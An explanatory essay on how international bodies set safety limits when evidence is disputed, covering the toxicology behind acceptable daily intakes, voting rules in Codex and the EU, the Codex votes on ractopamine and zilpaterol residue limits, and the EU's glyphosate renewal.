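# How bodies of several states decide on safety limits when the evidence is disputed

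## What states decide when they set a safety limit

A safety limit, or threshold, is a number above which the law forbids a product, an exposure or an activity, or attaches extra duties to it. Governments set such limits for pesticide residues on fruit, drug residues in meat, radioactivity in milk, catches from a depleted fish stock and, more recently, the computing power used to train an AI model. Many of these things cross borders. Meat that is legal in the country that produces it may be illegal in the country that imports it, and fish move in and out of national waters. So groups of states often set the limit together, in a committee or under a treaty.

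When several states set a safety limit together, the evidence about how much harm a given level does is usually incomplete, and the states have different things to lose from a limit that is too strict or too loose. Food chemicals are a good example of how they can still arrive at a limit, because toxicologists have followed roughly the same steps since the 1950s and have written down which steps require judgement.

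### From a dose in rats to a limit in meat

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) run two expert panels on chemicals in food. JECFA covers additives, contaminants and veterinary drugs, and JMPR covers pesticides. Their shared handbook, FAO/WHO's *Principles and Methods for the Risk Assessment of Chemicals in Food* (2020), describes a calculation that usually starts with tests on laboratory animals. Several groups of animals get different daily doses of the chemical, and one group gets none. Toxicologists then look for the highest tested dose that caused no detectable harm to the animals' organs, growth, development or lifespan. This dose is called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or "no-effect dose" for short. If the results differ between species, JECFA generally uses those from the most sensitive one.

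The toxicologists divide this dose by a safety factor (also called an uncertainty factor), most often 100. FAO/WHO explain the 100 as a factor of ten for the difference between the average test animal and the average human, multiplied by another factor of ten for the difference between the average human and a highly sensitive one. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person can swallow every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. APVMA's *Acceptable daily intakes for agricultural and veterinary chemicals* (2025), the Australian list, shows that national regulators do the same calculation.

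An inspector, however, tests a piece of meat rather than a person's lifetime diet, so the panels also recommend residue limits for individual foods. They start with the residue that remains when farmers use the drug as the authorities have approved it, then check whether somebody who eats a lot of such food stays under the acceptable intake. For veterinary drugs, JECFA assumes a fixed and large daily basket: 300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver, 50 g each of kidney and fat, 1.5 kg of milk, 100 g of eggs and 20 g of honey. If it cannot find limits that keep this basket below the acceptable intake, it recommends none. JMPR is less strict about pesticides and may still recommend a limit, with a note that the estimated intake is too high.

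Here is the whole chain with invented numbers. A company feeds a new cattle drug to rats at 0.1, 1 and 10 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. At 10 mg the rats develop liver damage. At 1 mg the toxicologists detect no harm, so 1 mg is the no-effect dose. Dividing by 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 0.01 mg per kilogram, which for an adult of 60 kg is 0.6 mg a day. Trials on treated cattle then show typical residues of 0.2 mg per kilogram in muscle, 1 mg in liver, 2 mg in kidney and 0.4 mg in fat, and farmers do not give the drug to dairy cows. The basket therefore contains

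0.06 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.28 mg,

which is less than 0.6 mg, and JECFA can recommend limits. It would set the one for muscle above the typical residue, near the top of the range that approved use produces, say at 0.5 mg per kilogram. Otherwise farmers who followed the label would keep breaking the law.

Meat slightly above the limit therefore does not make anyone ill. In the example, 300 g of muscle at 0.6 mg per kilogram would be illegal but would supply 0.18 mg of the drug, under a third of the acceptable intake. The excess is mostly a sign that a farmer did not use the drug as approved. The health judgement is made when the acceptable daily intake is set, and a dispute about the evidence can distort the final number most at that stage.

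### Where states can disagree

Suppose that three of the twenty rats on 1 mg had changes in the liver and none of the twenty untreated rats did. A difference like this can easily arise by chance in such small groups, and it is not significant by the usual statistical test. But toxicologists from another country might conclude that the drug caused the changes. The no-effect dose would then be 0.1 mg, and the acceptable intake for a 60 kg adult would fall to 0.06 mg a day. The basket holds nearly five times that amount, so JECFA would recommend no limit.

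With the group sizes typical in animal studies, FAO/WHO say, the real effect at a "no-effect" dose may lie anywhere between zero and 10% or more. They also note that a larger and better study can detect smaller effects, so a company that pays for one tends, perversely, to end up with a stricter limit. Toxicologists can instead use the benchmark dose. They fit a curve through the results at all doses, find the dose at which a chosen small share of animals responds, and take the lower end of the statistical range for that dose. Poor data then push the limit down instead of up. But regulators have to choose the share, and FAO/WHO warn that different choices (1%, 5% and 10% are all possible) can lead to different limits from the same experiment.

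States can also agree about every rat and still disagree about the safety factor. FAO/WHO concede that the factors were "to some degree determined arbitrarily" and that support from data came later, though reviews of how much people vary have found the second ten reasonable. JECFA has on occasion used 200, 500 or 1,000 when the studies were thin. JMPR has gone the other way, down to 25, for carbamates, a group of pesticides whose effect depends on the peak level in the blood. Applied to the invented drug, with its no-effect dose of 1 mg and its basket of 0.28 mg, the choice looks like this:

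| Safety factor | Acceptable intake per kg of body weight | Acceptable intake for a 60 kg adult | Is the basket (0.28 mg) below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 mg | 2.4 mg | Yes |
| 100 | 0.01 mg | 0.6 mg | Yes |
| 200 | 0.005 mg | 0.3 mg | Yes, barely |
| 500 | 0.002 mg | 0.12 mg | No |
| 1,000 | 0.001 mg | 0.06 mg | No |

Two governments can disagree about a limit without either making an error in toxicology. A government that thinks the studies call for a safety factor of 500 opposes setting a limit, which in practice means the drug can't be used, while one that accepts a factor of 100 sees no problem.

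States also decide how much harm to accept. For most chemicals, the panels assume that some dose is low enough to have no effect. They do not assume this for chemicals that damage DNA and cause cancer, so they do not use the no-effect method to set an acceptable daily intake for them. JECFA instead reports a margin of exposure, which is the ratio of a dose that measurably raises the number of tumours, usually in animals, to the dose people get from food. A margin of 10,000 is less worrying than a margin of 100, but no experiment can settle whether 10,000 is large enough. FAO/WHO leave that decision to the political side.

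Some authorities start from the animal result and assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, down to very small risks. If a dose gives cancer to 10% of animals, they take one hundred-thousandth of that dose to carry a risk of one in a million. A state that accepts a risk of one in 100,000 divides the dose by only 10,000, so its limit is ten times higher. JECFA decided against this method, partly because readers may mistake the results for real estimates of how many people will fall ill.

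A state may also object to the drug for reasons that have little to do with toxicology, for instance because its consumers do not want it or because the state sees no benefit in it. Outsiders often cannot easily tell why a delegation really objects. The committee is supposed to follow science, so a state with other objections has some reason to present them as doubts about the studies.

### The assessor and the manager

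International food standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint FAO/WHO body whose members are governments. Its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis*, adopted in 2003, make expert panels the main risk assessors, who estimate how much harm a given level of a substance does. The Commission and its committees are the risk managers, who decide which level is acceptable and adopt the limit. For this reason, the expert panel on pesticides, the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), calls its own scientific estimate a "maximum residue level" and uses "maximum residue limit" only for the number with legal force.

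A companion text for national authorities, the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working principles for risk analysis for food safety for application by governments* (2020), calls for a "functional separation" of risk assessment and risk management, "to the degree practicable". The aim is to protect the integrity of the science, avoid confusion about who does what, and reduce conflicts of interest. The qualification matters because risk managers commission the assessment, write the questions, set the timetable and secure the funding, so they influence the science before it starts. Assessors, in turn, make judgements about caution. An assessor who picks a factor of 200 over 100 is choosing how careful to be, but by the time the acceptable daily intake reaches governments, that choice looks like a scientific finding. A government that dislikes the result therefore has some excuse for reopening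 the argument among the risk managers, whose job is not to redo the toxicology and who need another way to settle the matter.

### How many votes

A decision rule sets the share and kind of votes that members need to adopt, change or reject a limit. It also sets what happens if they do not get those votes, though people usually quote only the voting requirement.

*Consensus* means that a body adopts a decision without a vote because no member present formally objects. The founding treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO) includes this definition, as Naidu (2026) explains in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*. A decision can therefore pass even if some members dislike it but stay silent, or are absent.

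*Unanimity* requires every member to agree. The WTO takes ordinary decisions by consensus, but an amendment to the consensus rule takes effect only once all members have accepted it. A government that ignores a proposal therefore lets it pass under consensus but blocks it under unanimity.

A *simple majority* is more than half, and the result can depend on whether that means half of the votes cast or half of all members. If 40 members of a 100-member body vote for a limit, 35 vote against and 25 abstain, the limit has a majority of the votes cast but not of the members. Codex members used a simple majority to adopt limits for ractopamine, a growth drug in meat.

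*A two-thirds majority* works the same way but with a higher threshold. In the body just described, the limit would need 50 of the 75 votes cast, or 67 votes if the rule counts all members. The WTO treaty requires a two-thirds vote to send an amendment to the members for acceptance when consensus fails, and a three-quarters vote to adopt a binding interpretation of the text.

A *qualified majority* is one that must be larger than a simple majority or meet several conditions. The best-known version is the European Union's. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a proposal normally needs the votes of at least 55% of the member states, which is 15 of 27, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. When the proposal does not come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or from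 its foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 of 27.

A blocking minority is a group of states just large enough to stop a proposal. In the EU, any thirteen states can do this, as can a smaller group of at least four with more than 35% of the population. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that the four-member minimum makes it harder for the larger states to join together to stop proposals. If three states with 40% of the population oppose a limit and the other 24 support it, the limit passes, even though its supporters have only 60% of the population, short of the 65% otherwise required. If a fourth state of any size joins the opponents, the limit fails.

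*A double majority* divides the members into two groups and requires a majority in each. For example, 20 states might produce a chemical and 30 only import it. If all 30 importers and 8 producers vote to restrict it, the proposal fails despite having 38 of 50 votes (76%), because 8 is not a majority of 20. The Council of the European Union also calls its rule a "double-majority rule", but the EU applies two tests to a single group of states, so "qualified majority" is the safer name for it.

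### What happens without them

The second part of a decision rule usually contains one or more of the following devices.

The *default outcome* is what applies if the members fail to decide. It may be the old limit, no limit, a ban, or the proposal itself. Under a silence procedure, for example, a draft limit takes effect unless a government objects by a deadline, so a government that doesn't reply counts as agreeing, even if it never read the draft.

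*Escalation* passes an undecided question to a higher or different body, which may have other members, another voting rule, or both. For instance, a committee of veterinary officials that cannot agree on a residue limit might have to refer the question to their ministers.

An *opt-out* lets a member exempt itself from a decision that binds the rest. The treaty has to provide for it and often sets a deadline or a condition for using it. For example, forty states might adopt a catch limit, and two of them might declare within 90 days that they will not apply it.

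When the evidence is incomplete, JECFA can set a temporary acceptable daily intake, normally with the safety factor doubled, and give the company a deadline for supplying the missing studies. When the studies have not arrived, JECFA has in some cases withdrawn the temporary value, but FAO and WHO report that in many others it has had to extend it.

Written defaults can also go unused for so long that members disagree about whether they still apply. The WTO treaty provides for a vote when members cannot reach consensus, but in practice they do not vote. Australia argued in the WTO's current reform debate that members can vote today and that only habit keeps them from doing so. According to Naidu, the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states replied that about 75 years of constant practice has made consensus the operative rule, and that voting now would depart from it.

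## Growth drugs in meat: limits adopted by simple majority

WTO members have a voting rule but do not use it. Members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission also prefer consensus, but they voted when they could not agree about drugs that make cattle and pigs grow faster.

Ractopamine, made by the American company Elanco, is one of these drugs and shifts nutrients in the animal's body from fat to muscle. *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science* (Lin 2013) cites an estimate that cattle given 200 mg a day before slaughter gain about 14 extra pounds (6.4 kg), worth about eight dollars a head to the meat industry. Farmers stop most veterinary drugs early enough for the residue to fall before slaughter, but ractopamine works in the last stage of the animal's life, so some of it remains in the meat. Around 2012, 25 countries allowed it as a growth promoter and 160 banned or restricted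 it. Countries that exported treated meat therefore wanted an international limit above zero, while many of the countries that banned the drug opposed setting any limit, because one would make the meat harder to refuse.

### Eight steps to a Codex limit

FAO and WHO created Codex in the early 1960s. By 2013 it had 186 members, 185 of them countries and the last the European Union. The full Commission takes the final decisions, and specialised committees do most of the drafting. For drug residues in meat, the drafting falls to the Committee on Residues of Veterinary Drugs in Foods (the veterinary drugs committee, for short). Lin describes the procedure as eight steps:

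1. A committee or a member proposes the work, and the Commission decides whether to start it.
2. JECFA assesses the risk and recommends limits. WHO picks the experts who judge toxicity, and FAO picks those who judge residues.
3. The secretariat sends the draft to governments, companies and campaign groups for comment.
4. The veterinary drugs committee considers the comments and may amend the draft.
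5. The Commission decides whether to adopt the text as an official draft standard.
6. The secretariat sends it out for a second round of comments.
7. The committee considers those comments and may amend the text again.
8. The Commission adopts the limit, drops it or holds it.

Holding a text at Step 8 means the drafting is over but Codex has no limit. The text can stay there for years, so the default is no limit if members cannot agree and nobody forces a vote.

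Under the Codex rules of procedure, members should make every effort to reach consensus before they vote. If they vote, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough to adopt a limit, and abstentions do not count. Lin points out that Codex has no clear rule for telling when members have reached consensus, which gives the chairperson a good deal of power. FAO's legal counsel has advised that the chairperson decides whether members have tried hard enough to reach consensus, and that the Commission can overrule that decision.

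### A voluntary limit with legal weight

Codex limits are voluntary, and a country can leave them out of its law, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023). Governments have still fought for years over these limits, though before 1995 they mostly didn't. A government that disliked a standard then announced that it would not follow it and let the others go ahead, as Lin recounts.

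The founding of the WTO gave Codex standards legal weight. One of its treaties, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), names Codex as the standard-setter for food safety. A national rule that conforms to a Codex standard counts as necessary for health and lawful under the treaty. If a government sets a stricter rule and another WTO member challenges it, the government has to justify the rule with scientific evidence and a risk assessment. WTO rulings are binding, and the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate.

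Suppose a country allows no ractopamine in beef and rejects a shipment that contains 8 micrograms per kilogram. Until July 2012, the exporting country had no Codex limit to cite. Since then, it has been able to cite a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram, and the importing country has to show why 8 is too much. The importing country may succeed, but it needs its own risk assessment.

WTO judges do not examine how Codex members agreed on a limit. Lin cites a ruling on the labelling of sardines in which the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, declined to look into how Codex had adopted a standard. A limit adopted by a narrow vote therefore has the same standing in a trade dispute as one that every government supported. An exporter gains a lot from a narrow win, and a country that bans a drug can no longer safely let other members adopt whatever limit they like.

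### Hormones and somatotropin

In 1995, the WTO's first year, Codex members voted on limits for growth hormones used in cattle. Lin, drawing on an article by Doaa Abdel Motaal, gives the result as 33 to 29 in favour, with 7 abstentions. The limits needed 32 of the 62 votes cast, so they passed with the support of 48% of the 69 members who took part. They would have failed if Codex had counted abstentions as votes against, as the EU does in its qualified-majority votes.

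The limits soon mattered in a WTO case that the United States brought against European restrictions on hormone-treated meat. Lin cites the panel's 1997 report, along with the sardines ruling, for the view that the WTO need not examine Codex's internal procedure. It was therefore no defence in a WTO case that the limits had passed by only four votes.

Draft limits for bovine somatotropin, by contrast, have been held at Step 8 for an unusually long time. The drug is a manufactured version of a cow's own growth hormone, and farmers inject it to raise milk yields. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the American delegation's account of the July 2012 meeting, dates the hold to 1995. At that meeting, opponents cited the health and welfare of the cows and a possible increase in antimicrobial resistance. The United States and others replied that these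 matters were outside Codex's mandate and that no food safety issue remained. The members did not vote but asked JECFA to update its scientific review and send it to the veterinary drugs committee, although a new study of residues cannot resolve the concern about animal welfare, at least.

### The evidence on ractopamine

JECFA first reviewed ractopamine in 1993 and found too little evidence to set an acceptable daily intake. By its next review, in 2004, it had a study of the drug's short-term effects on the human heart, sponsored by Eli Lilly, Elanco's parent company. The heart was an obvious concern because ractopamine is a beta-agonist, a type of drug that can make it beat faster. Drawing on this study, JECFA found a broad margin of safety, set an acceptable intake and recommended residue limits. It confirmed these conclusions in 2006, and again in 2010 after reviewing newer data from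 China.

Human data can make the safety factor of ten for differences between animals and people unnecessary. But the result depends on how many volunteers took part and how healthy they were, and a study of short-term effects cannot show what a small daily dose does over decades. A toxicologist could accept all the measurements and still ask for a larger safety factor to cover people with weak hearts. Lin mainly criticizes the process rather than the pharmacology, arguing that Codex should do more to avoid conflicts of interest and make its scientific work transparent. In this case, a company had sponsored a key study of its own corporate group's product.

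The limits that came out of this work are low. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) gives them as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, for both pigs and cattle. Take JECFA's standard daily basket of 300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver and 50 g of kidney, leave out the fat, and assume that every piece of meat is exactly at its limit. The eater then swallows

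3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5 micrograms

of ractopamine a day. This overstates the true intake, since typical residues are below the limits. But it shows where the drug is. Liver and kidney make up a third of the meat in this calculation and supply about three quarters of the ractopamine, so a diet with a lot of offal can be quite different from one with a lot of steak. The basket contains no lung. In 2012, according to USDA, a limit for lung was the only scientific question that JECFA still had to settle.

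China, the European Commission, Egypt, India, Japan, Russia and Turkey opposed the limits in 2011. They said that open questions about the safety data deserved further study. China wanted no decision until the risk assessment was complete. Supporters, including the United States, Canada, Brazil and Australia, answered that JECFA had reviewed all the available data three times, that it could revise the limits if new evidence appeared, and that endless delay would undermine its work.

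China also argued at the WTO that the deadlock in Codex proved there was no scientific consensus. This argument is weak because the deadlock was among governments, while JECFA had reached the same conclusion three times in a row, the last time with China's own data. China's stronger point was that the work on offal was unfinished, but that is a better reason to wait for a limit for lung than to have none for muscle.

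Some objections had nothing to do with toxicology. China observed that it and the EU together accounted for 70% of the world's pork production and more than 70% of its consumption, and that Codex would lose credibility if it adopted a standard that both opposed. USDA says the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns, not science. The United States was the leading supporter of the limits, so its description of the other side deserves some suspicion, but a discussion at the same 2012 meeting supports it. Members discussed whether JECFA should review another growth drug, zilpaterol. By USDA's account, the EU and others opposed even starting the review, arguing that it would waste time and money because the EU would block consensus on any resulting limit. The EU could hardly have been objecting to JECFA's findings on zilpaterol, because JECFA did not have any yet.

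### From holding to voting

The Commission considered the ractopamine limits in 2008, 2009 and 2010 without adopting any. In July 2011 the chairperson told members that they had made every effort to reach consensus, which is the condition for a vote. Members then argued for almost an hour about whether to hold one. China, the European Commission, India and Russia warned that a vote could split Codex beyond repair. The United States asked for a roll call, Australia, Brazil and Canada suggested a secret ballot, and Japan proposed voting on whether to hold a vote. (Lin takes some of these details from the National Health Federation, a non-governmental organisation, because the official report is less detailed.) The chairperson ruled against voting because most members seemed to favour consensus, but the United States persisted. Members voted by roll call to make the next ballot secret, and in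 that ballot they decided by 68 to 59, with 9 abstentions, not to vote on the limits.

A year later Ghana asked for a vote on adoption and the EU asked for secrecy. Three ballots followed:

| Question in July 2012 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the votes in secret? | 92 | 41 |
| Proceed to a vote on adoption? | 68 | 64 |
| Adopt the ractopamine limits? | 69 | 67 |

Seven members abstained on adoption, according to WHO. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, the smallest possible majority of the 136 votes cast. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed. The 69 supporters were 48% of the members taking part, the same share as in the hormone vote, and 37% of all Codex members at the time.

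Neither USDA nor Lin reports a decisive new experiment published between the two meetings, and USDA says that another round of debate produced no substantive change in positions. Yet the motion to hold a vote, which had failed 59–68 at the first meeting, passed 68–64 at the second. Because the ballots were secret, outsiders cannot tell whether some governments had changed their minds or different delegations had turned up. A handful of votes decided whether exporters would have a Codex limit to cite in trade disputes.

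The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations, or formal notes of disagreement, in the meeting report. The United States welcomed the limits but said that voting should remain a rare exception to consensus.

### Zilpaterol and the chairperson's decision tree

Members asked JECFA to review zilpaterol after FAO's legal counsel advised that drugs which met the criteria had always gone on the list, and that Codex needed predictable procedures. JECFA recommended limits for cattle far below those for ractopamine: 0.5 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 3.3 in kidney and 3.5 in liver (Leprêtre 2024). The same daily basket of meat as before would contain about 0.67 micrograms of zilpaterol if the meat were exactly at these limits.

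The veterinary drugs committee could not agree on the draft, and it had no means of voting because it was meeting online, so the draft stayed at Step 4. The Commission then asked its chairperson and vice-chairpersons to look for a compromise. In March 2022 they invited members to informal consultations, as recorded in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Informal Consultations on Zilpaterol Hydrochloride* (2022). The consultations did not produce a compromise either.

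Shortly before the Commission's session of November 2022, the chairperson, Steve Wearne of the United Kingdom, published a plan for what would happen if consensus failed again. His note, the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Conduct of discussions at CAC45* (2022), deals with a difficulty that usually stays hidden. Codex often adopts residue limits "at Step 5/8", in one go. When everybody agrees, nobody minds. But Wearne pointed out that this shorthand combines three decisions: adopting the draft at Step 5, skipping the second round of comments in Steps 6 and 7, and adopting the limit at Step 8. The rules allow members to skip the comments only if the committee recommends it, and this committee had recommended nothing. So he separated the decisions:

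| Question to the Commission | Majority if there is a vote | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the draft limits at Step 5? | Simple | Members can consider going further at once | Members discuss dropping or adjourning the work |
| Replace the normal procedure, for these limits and this session only, so that they can go straight to Step 8? | Two-thirds | Members consider final adoption | The draft goes to Step 6 for comments |
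| Adopt the limits at Step 8? | Simple | Codex has a limit | Codex has no limit |

Wearne intended to seek consensus on each question before calling a vote. He gave members more than the 24 hours' notice that the rules require for a change of procedure. He said his aim was to let the Commission reach any outcome that at least one member preferred.

The plan shows how much depends on the order and wording of the questions. A single vote on "Step 5/8" would have raised the question of which majority applied. Once the decisions were separate, opponents needed just over a third of the votes to delay the limits and at least half to stop them.

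Opponents of the draft got the delay. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines other standards debated* (2023) lists the EU, the UK, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China among the strong opponents, and the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe among the supporters. The University of Reading (2022) reported that members voted to adopt the draft at Step 5 and then refused to change the procedure. The draft moved to Step 6 but stayed with the Commission. It did not return to the veterinary drugs committee because the committee's chairperson, Brandi Robinson of the United States, said that members agreed on the risk assessment and that no technical work remained.

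### Staying out without standing in the way

By then the members had mostly stopped arguing about the toxicology. At the 2022 session they concluded that JECFA's assessment was a robust basis for the limits, though three recorded reservations. Wearne and his vice-chairpersons consulted about 90 members during 2023 and heard no further concerns about the science.

The Codex *Statements of Principle* address this situation by setting out the role of science in Codex decisions and the weight that members may give to anything else. If members agree on how well a standard protects health but disagree about other considerations, a member can "abstain from acceptance", which means declaring that it does not accept the standard while the others adopt it. This differs from abstaining in a ballot, which does not show whether the country will apply the limit, and from sustained opposition, which prevents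 consensus and leaves the others to choose between a vote and no decision.

The Statements do not explain how a chairperson should find out whether members agree on the science, so Codex drafted guidance on applying them, with a flowchart. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) calls the guidance useful in the infrequent cases where members broadly agree on the risk but differ over other matters. Wearne generally followed the draft when he chaired the zilpaterol debate of November 2023. He began with the risk assessment, and the Commission confirmed again that it was robust. Thailand did not dispute the assessment for muscle, liver and kidney, but repeated a concern about consumers who eat other offal. Wearne answered that members could propose limits for those tissues as new work.

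The UK proposed a footnote to the limits, under which trade in meat produced with zilpaterol "should only be on the basis of mutual agreement between the countries concerned". The UK hoped that this would make it easier for others to abstain from acceptance, and China and Thailand were interested. According to Leprêtre, the legal offices of FAO and WHO had advised against footnotes about how members adopted a standard, but noted that this one concerned how countries would apply it. The United States, Canada, Brazil and Uruguay opposed the footnote, arguing that it was unnecessary because Codex standards are voluntary, and that it would devalue the limits. Senegal wanted no double standard and urged opponents of the limits to record reservations, as members usually do.

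The EU offered to let the draft advance to Step 8 if the Commission then held it there. China and Thailand liked this because it would allow more time to reach agreement. The draft's supporters saw it as a repeat of their experience with ractopamine, and the United States, New Zealand, Canada and Ecuador rejected it.

With both compromises gone, the UK said that it would abstain from acceptance, which the Statements provide for as a way to register disagreement without blocking consensus. China, the EU, Russia, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and three others maintained their opposition, so there had to be a vote.

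USDA complains that opponents of the zilpaterol limit declined to follow the usual practice of recording reservations. The EU did follow it at the same session for several pesticide limits, which the Codex Commission then adopted without a vote. One likely reason for treating zilpaterol differently is that a country that abstains from accepting a limit keeps it out of its own law but does not stop Codex from adopting it. The WTO rule, as Lin describes it, refers to the Codex standard and not to the list of countries that accepted it, so the EU would still have had to defend a ban on zilpaterol meat against the Codex limit. Opponents may also have wanted to show voters at home that they had opposed the limit to the end. They risked little by blocking consensus, since at worst they would lose a vote.

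### The votes of November 2023

Wearne had again published his questions about the draft maximum residue limits (MRLs) beforehand, in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Discussion of Draft MRLs for Zilpaterol Hydrochloride at CAC46*. The comment rounds were complete this time, so members did not need to change the procedure, which would have required a two-thirds majority. They only had to decide, by simple majority, whether to advance the draft to Step 8 and whether to adopt it there. If they voted against adoption, the discussion would end.

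Delegates voted 86 to 51 to advance the limits and 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time. Only delegates in the room could vote. Adoption needed 69 of the 137 votes cast. The limits would also have passed if abstentions had counted as votes against, since 88 is 59% of 148. Under a two-thirds rule, they would have failed, because supporters would have needed 92 votes. The year's delay spared supporters the only vote that required a two-thirds majority.

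Some developing countries that do not permit zilpaterol wanted the limits anyway, Leprêtre reports, because they needed a number against which to check imported meat. Others thought the limits might allow their own farmers to use the drug. The split was therefore not simply between countries that use the drug and countries that ban it. A Codex limit helps a government that can't afford to do its own toxicology, even if the government has no view on growth drugs.

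### What the losing side did

The opponents kept their own rules. During the debate, the United Arab Emirates said that it prohibits growth promoters in meat production and intended to ban imports containing them, and it invoked its rights under the SPS Agreement. Other members submitted written statements for the meeting report. Jukes (2023) explains in *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* that the matter is closed until new data appear and members ask to revisit it.

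After the ractopamine vote, Burkard warned in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) that a tendency towards majority voting could undermine the universality of food standards and the legitimacy of Codex. Lin is less sure that consensus deserves so much deference, and asks whether a standard based on sloppy science but accepted by everyone is more legitimate than one based on sound science and passed by a slim majority.

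Burkard's worry about legitimacy is hard to test, but there was no sign of a general shift to voting at the 2023 session. The Commission put only the zilpaterol limits to a vote and adopted everything else by consensus, including 426 pesticide limits, some of them over recorded reservations. It adopted the zilpaterol limits eleven years after those for ractopamine, so even for growth drugs, members still resorted to a vote only after a decade of failing to agree.

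The rules have changed little. In 2023 the Commission called the draft guidance on the Statements of Principle "serviceable", left it available to chairpersons, and planned to revisit it after more experience. It had excluded any revision of the Statements from this work, and members still disagreed about footnotes. Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Codex Alimentarius*, a law firm's account of the July 2026 session, describes veterinary-drug amendments concerning the forms for nominating drugs for review and for extending existing limits to other species. The Commission also adopted new limits for veterinary drugs at that session, with some reservations. It held a secret ballot on whether Spain or South Korea should host the committee on fish, but not on the drug limits.

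## Glyphosate: two votes without a majority, then a decision by the Commission

In November 2023, 17 European Union states voted to renew the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, 3 voted against and 7 abstained. Under the EU's rule the vote had no result, because the seven states that abstained contain more than half of the EU's population. The European Commission then renewed the approval for ten years on its own authority. If the EU left abstentions out of the count, as Codex members do, the proposal would have passed by 17 votes to 3.

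Glyphosate is the most widely used herbicide. Farmers typically spray it before sowing so that they can plough less, and the European farm lobby Copa and Cogeca maintains that no equivalent alternative exists, according to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023). The EU approves a herbicide's active substance for a fixed number of years, and each member state then decides which products containing it to allow on its market.

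The dispute was mostly over how many years the renewal should last. EU law allows up to 15. The Commission proposed ten, France wanted seven, the previous renewal had run for five, and opponents wanted none. The draft also set more familiar limits, which the Commission listed in a Q&A that EUbusiness reprinted as *Renewal of the approval of glyphosate* (2023). It capped five impurities in the manufactured chemical. It also capped the amount farmers may spray, unless a risk assessment shows that a higher rate is acceptable for small plant-eating mammals such as voles, and banned spraying to dry out a crop before harvest.

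### The examination procedure

EU laws often leave the details to the Commission, under the supervision of committees of member states. The rules for these committees are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). For health and safety measures the Commission normally has to use the "examination procedure", which runs as follows:

1. The Commission writes a draft and sends it to a committee of national representatives. For pesticides this is the Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed. A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. Members normally have at least 14 days before they meet, and they can suggest amendments.
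2. The committee votes by qualified majority (at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the population). A qualified majority in favour obliges the Commission to adopt the draft. A qualified majority against forbids it. Any other result counts as "no opinion".
3. After "no opinion", the Commission may adopt many kinds of draft anyway, but not one that concerns the health or safety of humans, animals or plants. It can return to the committee with an amended draft within two months, or take the draft to the Appeal Committee within one month.
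4. The Appeal Committee normally meets between two and six weeks later and votes by the same qualified majority. A majority in favour again obliges the Commission to adopt the draft, and a majority against forbids it. If there is "no opinion" this time, the Commission may adopt the draft alone.

The Appeal Committee is unusual for an appeal body because it contains the same states as the first committee, voting by the same rule. Governments can send more senior representatives, the chair can change the text, and everyone has had a few more weeks to consider the proposal. Unless this leads a government to change its vote, the second result will be the same as the first.

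As a political restraint, the regulation's preamble states that on sensitive subjects such as food safety, the Commission "will, as far as possible," avoid going against any "predominant position" in the Appeal Committee that opposes a measure. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "predominant".

The chair can also consult the committee in writing under a silence procedure, which counts a government as agreeing unless it objects or abstains by the deadline.

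### What the agencies disagreed about

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticide risks for the EU, concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". According to the European Commission's history of the first renewal, the Commission sought a third view, from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), because of this disagreement.

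People often explain the dispute by the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is a capacity to do harm at some dose, and risk is the chance of that harm at the doses people get. A chemical can therefore be a cancer hazard but pose very little risk to someone who eats traces of it in bread. IARC classifies hazards and EFSA assesses risks, so both could in principle be right.

But this explains only part of the disagreement, because ECHA, like IARC, classifies hazards. According to EFSA, ECHA assessed glyphosate's hazardous properties without considering how likely exposure was, and EFSA based its risk assessment on the result. ECHA decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, so ECHA and IARC gave different answers to much the same question.

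IARC and the EU agencies had not looked at quite the same evidence. IARC uses published studies, and it considered the commercial mixtures that farmers spray as well as glyphosate itself. The EU agencies assess the active substance, and they have the manufacturers' own studies as well as the published ones. The difference between substance and mixture matters in practice. In 2016 the EU banned POE-tallowamine, an ingredient of some glyphosate products, but kept glyphosate itself on the market.

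ECHA's answer also mattered more legally than a third opinion normally would. EU pesticide law generally bars substances that the EU classifies as known or presumed human carcinogens, almost regardless of how low people's exposure is. If ECHA had agreed with IARC, glyphosate would probably have lost its approval even if EFSA had estimated that exposure was low.

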